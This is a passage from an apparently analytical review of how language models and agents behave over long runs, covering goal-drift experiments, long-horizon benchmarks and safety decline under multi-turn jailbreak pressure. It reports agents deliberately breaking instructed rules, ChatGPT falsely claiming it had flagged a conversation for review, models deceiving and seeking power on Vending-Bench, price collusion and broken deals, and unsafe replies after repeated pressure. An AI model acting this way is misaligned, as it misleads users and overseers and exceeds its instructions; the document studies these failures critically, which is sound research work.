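Selecting successes creates the opposite problem, an apparent decline when the model hasn't changed. Li, Krishnan and Padman kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct. Suppose that a model always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly every time it is asked. Among the questions it answered correctly at first, it would be right only 83% of the time when asked again. A test of social pressure should therefore include a control group in which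 the user only repeats the question, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for giving in to pressure.

### Judges and simulated users

Many studies use one language model to judge the tested model's replies and another to play the user. Both read a transcript that grows with every turn, so their behaviour may change even if the tested model's behaviour stays the same.

A judge with a constant error rate can create a falling curve. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1% of turns, and each run ends at the first reported failure, a perfect model would get through 20 turns without a reported failure 82% of the time, and 100 turns only 37% of the time. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by having the judge check every reported conflict a second time. Human experts then reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four. In all four, the judge may have reported a conflict that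 wasn't there.

The choice of judge still mattered. Five of GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs ended without a conflict when GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, but none did when GPT-5.2 was. The three judges ranked the kinds of failure in the same order, so the choice matters less for comparing them than for estimating how long a model can last.

These checks average over whole runs, so they can't show whether a judge becomes stricter or more lenient as the transcript grows. Direct measurements of this seem scarce. Models often find information less reliably in longer texts, which suggests a judge would miss more contradictions late in a run and make the later turns look better than they are. But the judge in this experiment also received a list of established facts, which grew as the story went on. The narrator therefore had more facts to contradict at turn 50 than at turn 1, and may have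 faced a harder test.

Researchers can measure a judge's stability by planting known good and bad replies early and late in the transcript. If the judge catches fewer of the bad replies later, or rejects more of the good ones, part of the curve's shape comes from changes in the judge's accuracy. Researchers should also keep the number of relevant facts the same at both points, or they won't be able to tell whether the judge became less accurate or the replies became harder to judge.

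A simulated user can also have a large effect. When Ma and colleagues replaced the hostile player with the cooperative one, the number of GPT-4o-mini runs that ended without a conflict rose from 5 to 19. That experiment compared two fixed instructions, so it doesn't show that a simulated player changes during a run. But if a player became more hostile over time or strayed from its instructions, the narrator could appear to degrade even though only the player had changed.

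Researchers can check for this by moving a late user message to early in the conversation, provided it still makes sense there. If the model fails just as often, the message was harder and the model hadn't declined. Using the same prewritten messages in every run also keeps the user's side of the conversation constant.

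## Whether agents lose their goals over long runs

Goal drift means that an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal during a run. METR's success rates can't show whether this has happened, because they also count failures by agents that were still trying to do what the user wanted.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides drift into two kinds. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the agent reads later in the run, for example because a summary left it out. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the text, but the model fails to connect it with the thing it is about. An agent could also read and understand its goal but follow something else, and several experiments suggest this happens quite often.

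### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent received a budget, looked up stocks and traded. The fastest-growing stocks were also the polluting ones, so the agent couldn't pursue both goals at once.

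The experiment had four settings. In the baseline, nothing pushed the agent away from its goal. In the pressure setting, the agent spent 30 steps reading news articles and emails that argued for the other goal, along with unrelated questions from colleagues. A pension fund might complain about low returns, but no message directly told the agent to change its goal. If the agent strayed, it began to see articles praising its new direction.

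In the goal-switching setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise emissions. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the researchers scored the ten steps after it. The last setting combined goal switching with pressure.

The main score compares each run with a baseline run:

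drift through action = φ_b − φ_e if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget the agent put into stocks that fit its goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share in the run under test. If the agent put 80% of its budget into those stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A similar score, drift through inaction, measures how much of the portfolio the agent failed to move out of the wrong stocks after a switch. The researchers repeated every condition with 20 random seeds, which varied details such as the messages the agent received.

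Pressure had a large effect when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. Also telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore emissions removed nearly all the drift.

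The scores for the weaker prompt probably overstate the effect of pressure, because every baseline run used the stronger prompt. An agent told only to maximise profits may give some weight to emissions from the first step, since the prompt doesn't rule that out. Comparing it with an agent told to ignore emissions would then show drift even if its behaviour didn't change during the run.

Goal switching was harder. With the stronger prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 of its runs with a goal switch, including those with a 64-step profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, it was only slightly slow to sell its old stocks. People often cite this result as near-perfect adherence beyond 100,000 tokens, but the same model's drift score was above 0.9 with a vaguer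 prompt and a much shorter run.

At the end, the researchers asked the agents to state their goal, and the answers mostly matched the agents' behaviour. After a switch under pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to have lost track of the goal itself, not only of how to carry it out.

### A score that can't go below zero

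Cutting the score off at zero makes it too high on average. Suppose an agent doesn't drift at all, but its investments vary a little by chance, so that the difference between a test run and its baseline has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Half of the differences are negative and become zero, while the positive half stay as they are. For a bell-shaped distribution the average score is then

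0.05 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.02

The score is positive even though the agent hasn't drifted. Running more seeds doesn't fix this, because Arike and colleagues cut off each difference before averaging. If they had averaged 20 differences before applying the cut-off, the expected score would be below 0.005.

The bias also grows with the noise. If the standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.15 in longer runs, the average score would rise from 0.02 to 0.06, and a chart would show drift increasing with length. Reporting the plain difference, including negative values, would avoid the problem.

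This matters for small effects, such as a slight rise in drift as the history gets longer. It can't explain scores of 0.5 or 0.9, and it can't have affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 zeros, since random variation would have made some of them positive.

The score also makes a sudden decline look gradual, because it pools all the steps so far. If an agent abruptly changed its goal at step 15, its curve would rise gradually from there to step 30.

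### Length, imitation or somebody else's history

Arike and colleagues then ran three ablations to find out why longer profit phases led to more drift. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. All three ablations left out the 64-step phases to reduce computing costs.

To test the effect of distance alone, one experiment replaced the whole profit phase with a single user message that repeated one token until it was equally long. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks, and drift rose only slightly as the filler got longer.

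This counts against distance as the main cause, but one repeated token is unusually easy to ignore because it contains no facts, decisions or anything resembling an instruction. Blank filler did lower the scores of small models in experiments by Du and colleagues, but it's a poor substitute for 32 quarters of trading. It also replaces dozens of turns with one. A fairer control would be an equally long series of turns in which the agent does unrelated work.

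To test whether imitation causes drift, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to drift more in this one too. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as models repeat their own wrong answers. Switching goals would then be difficult because the agent has to act differently from every example in its history.

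The experiment shows that bad examples can disrupt an agent's behavior. But an agent that copies random strings can't call the trading tools, and the score counts this as maximum drift, even though the agent has stopped working rather than pursued profits when it should be cutting emissions. Most of the correlations with the original results were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence "only suggestive".

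The last ablation swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some investments against its goal when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase, which it had never done after its own. Most of these differences were not significant either. The acting model mattered more than the history, since a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they continued.

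### Taking over from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and ten seeds. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still drifted. The system prompt was even more explicit than the strong one from 2025, so these results don't show how the newer models would handle a vague goal.

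The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the system prompt.

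All of these continuations started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the ten seeds don't show how the models would respond to a different history. Results also varied a lot between seeds for most models, so small changes in the text seem to matter.

With goal switching, models that took over from another model inherited more drift from a long run than from a short one. The agents had to favour low emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then return to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the next ten steps, and then a newer model took over for ten more. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift, while after the 16-step phase the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did too.

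The way Menon and colleagues scored drift could produce much of this difference:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total

Unlike the 2025 score, this one can return to zero when an agent corrects itself, but it counts old holdings as well as new decisions. Suppose a model inherits 40 quarters' worth of investments in the wrong stocks, puts the next ten quarterly budgets into the right ones and sells nothing. Ignoring price changes, 20% of the portfolio is now right and the drift score is 0.8. The same decisions after only 20 inherited quarters would give 0.67, so a longer inherited history alone can raise the score.

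Menon and colleagues report that most models invested their new money correctly after the 32-step phase but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. They count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including its existing holdings. That is a reasonable test of obedience, but these models hadn't forgotten the goal. GPT-5-mini was otherwise one of the two most reliable models, but it too stopped following the goal perfectly when the researchers removed the sentence about existing holdings from the prompt.

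In a further test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions instead. The models received no notice of the change, so their history showed them apparently ignoring an emissions goal from the beginning. The GPT and Gemini models changed course immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason first. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, which is the clearest example in either study of a model following its own past behaviour over its instructions.

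Menon and colleagues also tested whether the results held in a hospital simulation, which they ran with five seeds. The agent ordered a queue of emergency patients and had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to go by medical need. The drift score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Over 45 steps, most newer models followed the rule, but the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely recovered, so inherited drift was much weaker than in the trading simulation.

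Agents may recover better in the hospital test because sorting a queue is simpler than rebuilding a portfolio and there are no old holdings to sell. The test also shows that goal drift isn't always a fault in the ordinary sense, since many people would want an agent to break its instructions and move a dying patient ahead of an insured one with a sprained ankle.

### When training favours the other goal

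The emails that worked best in the original trading experiment appealed to values that models learn in training, such as being helpful to pensioners. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this directly with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks in one run while following a rule in its system prompt. One rule required the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, which is bad security practice, and another prohibited this. Comments in the code contained arguments against whichever rule applied, and control runs had no such comments.

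The order of the tasks was random in each of the ten runs per condition, so harder tasks couldn't pile up at the end.

Violations rose mostly when the comments were in favor of security or privacy. In one condition, GPT-5 mini had a rule to skip a security check to save time, while the comments were in favor of the check. A judge model found no deliberate violations at the first task, but found them in every run by the ninth. When the rule required the check and the comments were in favor of speed, GPT-5 mini hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke a rule without pressure, but increasingly left out the passwords when instructed to in comments. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, sometimes breaking a privacy rule to keep customer data more useful.

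If the agents had only been forgetting their instructions, they should have broken opposite rules about equally often. The difference suggests that they broke the rules at least partly by choice. Some violations look like errors, though. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also left out the passwords more often over time in the control runs, and the judge didn't classify those cases as deliberate.

Saebo and colleagues list accumulated context as one of three factors behind drift. But an agent at task 9 has both a longer history than an agent at task 1 and more exposure to comments arguing against the rule. To separate the two, researchers could leave the first eight tasks free of comments and put all the arguments into the ninth. If violations at task 9 were as common as in the original setup, the arguments alone would explain the rise.

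### Does drift level off?

Most of these experiments test whether drift occurs, but *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it keeps growing. The paper concluded that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower.

They measured how far a model's predictions differ from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behaviour that fits the goal:

D = Σ q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

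Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model assigns to a possible next token y, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 assigns to it. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more.

In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in exactly three formal bullet points while the user asked for changes such as a more conversational tone or personal anecdotes. The other task used τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests about flights or shop orders, but the tested models played the customers rather than the agent. The τ-Bench results are useful to anyone using simulated users, but they are only indirect evidence about assistants.

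Divergence fluctuated in both tasks without an obvious upward trend. In τ-Bench, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in the three models and raised a judge model's scores from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. This is fairly good evidence that reminders help, and it is consistent with the gains from repeating instructions in other experiments.

The claim about a stable level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues describe a "restoring force" that pulls a model back when it has strayed too far. To show it, they fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

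Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ

All the slopes b were negative, which means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise toward a stable level, −a/b, where the expected change is zero.

Pure noise would also give a negative slope. Suppose D varies at random around a fixed average with variance σ², and its value at one turn has no influence on the next. Because of regression to the mean, a turn that happens to be high will usually have a lower one after it. The slope is the covariance of the change with the current value, divided by the variance of the current value:

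b = [Cov(Dₜ₊₁, Dₜ) − Var(Dₜ)] ÷ Var(Dₜ) = (0 − σ²) ÷ σ² = −1

The model in this example never strays, so nothing pulls it back, yet the fitted line would still explain half of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.5).

The published results for the rewriting task look a lot like this:

| | Slope b | R² | Estimated stable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, with reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
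| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

Four of the six slopes are within 0.25 of −1. The slope of −2.44 doesn't fit a stable level. In the fitted equation, it would make each deviation 1.44 times as large as the last and opposite in direction, so the divergence would swing more and more widely. The estimated level for Llama-3.1-70B rose with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

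A negative slope can occur even when the model is steadily declining. If divergence rose by one point per turn over eight turns, with random variation of about four points around the trend, the expected slope would be roughly −0.8. The method would give a stable level just above the average, even though the model was steadily moving away from the reference.

Eight turns are also very few for a claim about long-run behaviour, and the τ-Bench conversations had only about ten. The published rank correlations for the rewriting task are typical of values computed from seven data points, so each line was probably fitted to the seven changes between eight turns. It is hard to distinguish a flat curve from a slowly rising one with so little data.

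Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also an imperfect measure of goal adherence. Two models can word a correct answer differently, which raises the divergence even if neither has lost the goal. If both models gave in to the user's requests for anecdotes, the divergence could stay flat even though both had abandoned their instructions.

Researchers could better test for a restoring force by inserting an off-goal reply at turn 20 and comparing the following turns with an unedited replay. If the difference shrank over the next few turns, something would be bringing the model back toward its goal.

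### Runs that last for hours

The trading and programming experiments are short compared with agents' typical runs in late 2026. Newer studies follow agents for hours or through a simulated year, but they rarely include controlled comparisons.

As the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out, a long task also doesn't necessarily mean a long context, because the software running the agent may summarise or discard earlier steps. Whether the agent keeps to its goal then depends on the software as much as on the model.

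Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, had agents build 3D browser games from a written specification and an empty folder. A typical build took several hours and about 1,000 calls to the model, and the software compacted the context several times along the way. The researchers divided each run into quarters, drew up to eight of the agent's actions at random from each, and had a reviewing model decide whether each action still served the task. These are the shares that did in the largest tasks:

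| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |

Across all tasks, the share was between 96% and 100% for each of the four models, including GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 seems to have started low because most of its lapses broke rules about how to work, such as the rule against coding when it should only be planning, which applies early in a run. Excluding such lapses raises its overall share from 96.1% to 99.3%.

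On large tasks, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions in the first half followed its own initial plan, compared with 91.4% in the last quarter. Nearly all the other actions still served the goal, and they often departed from the plan because the scope of the game had changed after the agent wrote it. A test that compared late actions only with the original plan would have wrongly counted this as drift.

These are some of the best results so far for agents in long, realistic work, but the conditions were favourable. Nothing in the task pushed the agents toward a different goal. The agents also kept a written plan and a progress record, and handed parts of the work to sub-agents with fresh contexts. The high scores therefore don't show that a model would stay on task if it had only its own long history to rely on.

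Bai and colleagues used the logs of finished builds, so an agent that lost its goal badly enough to abandon the game may not appear in the sample. Rare lapses are also easy to miss. If 1% of an agent's actions served some other purpose, a sample of 32 actions would include none of them 72% of the time. Two reviews of the same action agreed in 92.3% of cases, but reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time anyway.

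### A simulated year in business

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports more signs of decline. Eight models each ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, with two chances a day to act. Each model did three runs with ReAct, a simple kind of agent software, and three with Hermes, a fuller one with memory and planning tools, for a total of 48 runs. When a history grew long, the software had the model summarise it.

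Several agents became much less active over the year. Under ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter and 23% in the last. One Kimi K2.6 agent concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed almost fully active all year under ReAct, acting in 99.4% of its opportunities even in its least active 30 days. Three people without experience in online retail also stayed active throughout and earned far more than any model.

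An agent can do less without losing its goal, however. A shop with good products may need less attention than a new one. Qwen3.7-Max under Hermes made more money than any other agent, about 59,000 yuan on average, even though its activity fell to 22% in its quietest month. GPT-5.6 Sol under ReAct was far busier and ended with about 41,000. Activity alone is therefore a poor measure of goal adherence, although the people earned much more, about 218,000 yuan, which suggests that most agents missed many opportunities.

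Some individual errors are easier to interpret. On day 282, a Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered the simulation's end date as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It was still trying to make money, and it corrected the error only after day 285 had passed. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and its range shrank from 47 products to three. Both agents kept their goal but misjudged their situation, which is closer to the harm from earlier mistakes than to goal drift.

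None of this separates the effect of a long history from the effect of the shop's condition. By day 300, an agent may have little money, a poor rating or a bad set of products because of its earlier choices. As with the customer service agents, researchers could replace the history at that point with a short, accurate summary and see whether the agent became more active and earned more.

The best-known test of this kind is Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year, spans many millions of tokens and averages each model's score over five runs. According to a slide from an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other tests on the slide.

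The score is the money left at the end, which depends on business skill, luck and persistence. A chart in the same talk shows GPT-5.5 overtaking Claude Fable 5 late in the year. Claude Fable 5 may have gotten worse, or GPT-5.5 may have improved or made investments that took longer to pay off.

There is less evidence from runs that are long in real time. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that worked for ten days and reproduced a published machine learning result. This shows that an agent can stay useful over a very long run, but it consulted a human about two dozen times, and each exchange could have put it back on course. It was also a single run, with no comparison run without human help.

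In some of these simulations, the more serious problem is what models will do to reach their goal. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards that behaviour after the better-behaved Claude Opus 4.8. In a competitive version of the test, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. An agent that cheats its competitors to earn more is still pursuing profit, so it could get a perfect score on a test of goal drift.

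## Whether safety behaviour weakens in long conversations

Whether a model stays safe is a separate question from whether it keeps to its goal. For a chatbot, safe behaviour mostly means refusing harmful requests and responding well to people in distress. The evidence that safe behaviour weakens in long conversations comes from a few well-documented disasters and from tests in which a simulated user keeps pressing for something harmful.

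### A million words with ChatGPT

For nearly a month in 2025, Allan Brooks had conversations with ChatGPT in which it convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands. It told him he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to alert the US National Security Agency. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain over a million words, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined. (Steven Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI.)

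When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a serious incident. This was untrue, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function.

The transcripts are strong evidence that ChatGPT could behave very badly for weeks, but much weaker evidence that it got worse. The false promises came at the end, but a new conversation might have produced them too. Adler proposes giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features, which would help as much at the start of a conversation as late in it. He also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Plotting the share of flagged messages week by week would show whether the behaviour deteriorated, though only for one user.

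The model also can't have processed all those words at once. A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, roughly ten times the context limit of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. By the last week, ChatGPT's replies from the first week could affect its output only if the software carried them forward or somebody had repeated them since.

### Why the known cases are long

We know about Brooks because his conversations went wrong and he told people. Someone who chats for a month without problems has no reason to contact a journalist. If reporters find five failures in long conversations, there might have been 5,000 such conversations or five million, so the failure rate could be 0.1% or 0.0001%. To tell whether length matters, we would also need the failure rate for short conversations. Failures in short conversations rarely make the news, partly because a delusion that builds over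 a month can't develop in three messages.

Complaints to the company wouldn't necessarily provide the missing information. Brooks sent OpenAI's support team a detailed report of psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures measure distress among users, not failures by ChatGPT, and they combine conversations of every length. Even failure rates broken down by conversation length would be hard to interpret, because people in a crisis may talk for longer.

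A long conversation can also be harmful without the system's behaviour getting worse. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, discuss Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot that repeatedly recommended restricting calories. Tessa followed fixed rules instead of generating its replies. The harm could build up because users kept receiving the same kind of bad advice.

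### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. By October it had trained a new version of GPT-5 to recognise distress better and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A break may well help the person, but it doesn't change the model's context.

OpenAI also built a test from long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because a failure was likely. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. The new GPT-5 scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two sets contained different material, so the higher figure for the first doesn't show that GPT-5 was safer in long conversations.

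OpenAI compared models over long conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. It concluded that the new model's safety "holds up better", which implies that safety had declined more in the comparison model. The cause is still unclear, because the history grows and the user's requests change as these conversations go on. Small changes would also be hard to interpret, because clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

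In May 2026 OpenAI reported further gains from training ChatGPT to connect warning signs. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 16% in cases involving harm to others and by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% and 39%, respectively. A model can miss signs spread this way even when each conversation is short, so part of the problem seems to be that it lacks earlier information or doesn't use it. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

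### Fifty-one turns of pressure

Salmani and Lewis tested this directly on three open models with two harmful requests, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up. Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify harmful text, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

In one run of Llama-3.2-3B with the first request, the share of safe replies fell from almost 100% to roughly 45% by depth 11. People could easily take this for turn 11, but Salmani and Lewis count the user's messages and the model's replies separately. Depth 11 is the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st. These are the shares of safe replies for all three models:

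| | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, first request | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, second request | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, first request | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, second request | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, first request | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, second request | 100% | 52% | 36% |

For the first six turns, the researchers generated a complete tree of conversations. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each, and so on until there were 2,048 replies at the sixth turn. They did this ten times for each model and request. The first-turn figure therefore comes from only 20 replies, so 85% would mean 17 out of 20, and all later replies in a tree descend from the same two. For longer conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request. These numbers are large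 enough to make the fall convincing, but two requests are too few to tell how common it is.

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96% at turn 1 to 49% at turn 6 and 31% at turn 51. It fell by about nine percentage points per turn up to turn 6 and by less than half a point per turn afterwards. Most of the decline therefore happened within six turns, which few people would call a long conversation.

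Salmani and Lewis scored each reply separately and let the conversation continue after an unsafe one, so the curve could have gone back up. Failures merely adding up over the conversation can't explain why it fell. However, an unsafe reply stays in the context and may make further unsafe replies more likely, like the earlier mistakes in the running-total experiment.

Suppose a model has a 15% chance of giving an unsafe reply after a safe one, and a 7% chance of giving a safe reply after an unsafe one. If 96% of first replies are safe, 50% will be safe at turn 6 and 32% at turn 51, which is very close to the measured averages even though neither chance changes during the conversation. Fixed chances can't be the whole explanation, because the example levels off after about 20 turns and Salmani and Lewis describe a decline that continues beyond that. They could check how much of the decline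 fixed chances explain by counting how often the models switched in each direction at each turn.

They don't claim to have found the cause. They say they aren't trying to show that length alone is responsible, since the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all grow together. They add that their results don't show accumulated context to be the sole cause.

A much shorter test casts more doubt on length as the cause. *TAF-MED* (2026) describes 4,000 three-turn conversations with people who said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. If the second message was simply the hardest to answer safely, the turn number did not cause these changes.

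### Less willing to refuse, or less able to recognise harm

All these results concern harmful requests. In signal detection terms, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one a false alarm. (This is a slight simplification, because a model can also respond safely to a harmful request without refusing all of it.) A fall in refusals here is therefore a fall in hits, and as with the radar observers, it has at least two possible explanations.

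Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at turn 1 and 60% at turn 50. It also refuses 20% of a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

| | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |
| Turn 50, if it has become more permissive | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 |
| Turn 50, if harmful requests are harder to recognise | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |

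The developer of the more permissive model could restore the rates from turn 1 by making it stricter. If the model has instead become worse at recognising harm, making it stricter would cause it to refuse 71% of the harmless requests, and a nurse would find it almost useless.

Salmani and Lewis's simulated user pursued a harmful aim throughout, so the experiment provides only the hit rate. Llama Guard labelled many of the user's later messages safe, but these can't be counted as harmless requests, because an innocent-looking message may still be part of the harmful plan. Without refusal rates for harmless requests at the same turn, we can't tell whether the change was in the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or in their threshold for refusing. *TAF-MED*'s rates of unsafe replies have the same limitation.

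If the threshold did move, it became more permissive, which would be a failure in its own right. A radar observer who learns that signals are rare has good reason to report fewer of them. But when a user has already asked a model for something dangerous five times, there is reason to expect a sixth attempt, so the model should refuse more readily.

Developers measure both kinds of error, though not necessarily at each turn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless ones. Changing only the refusal threshold would improve one at the expense of the other, so this suggests that the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But OpenAI compared different models, not early and late turns.

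OpenAI tested whether giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs made ordinary chats worse. Users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is a useful check on everyday quality, but ordinary chats contain few requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, so a rise in such refusals could easily go unnoticed.

A developer can also move the threshold on purpose. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can be more conservative with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. If someone is flagged partway through a conversation, the later refusals could come from a stricter setting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its newest models for high-risk requests after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) less well than before.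 More refusals after such a change wouldn't prove that the models had become better at recognising harm.

### Harder requests, better attackers and more attempts

Even a real decline in a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may come from the requests getting harder to judge rather than from the model. For example, earlier signs of distress can change the meaning of an ordinary question. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on such cases, using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

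Users also learn as a conversation goes on. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, the attackers probe the model, study its answers and change their strategy. By the tenth message, an attacker may have found an approach that would have worked on the same model in the first message.

Salmani and Lewis tried to rule this out by having Llama Guard classify the simulated user's messages as well. The share labelled safe generally rose, staying near or above half for much of the conversation after depth 30 to 40, while the model's replies became less safe. Increasingly explicit requests therefore don't explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis go too far in saying the decline is "not caused by increasingly unsafe or effective adversarial prompts". They warn elsewhere in the paper that the labels don't measure effectiveness, and a mild message may be more effective than a blunt one.

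The messages might also have become milder for other reasons. Once a model has started to help, the user has less need to state the harmful aim openly. The simulated user is also a language model in a long conversation, and it may have drifted from its instructions to be adversarial. Each model faced a copy of itself, so the simulated user differed across the three models.

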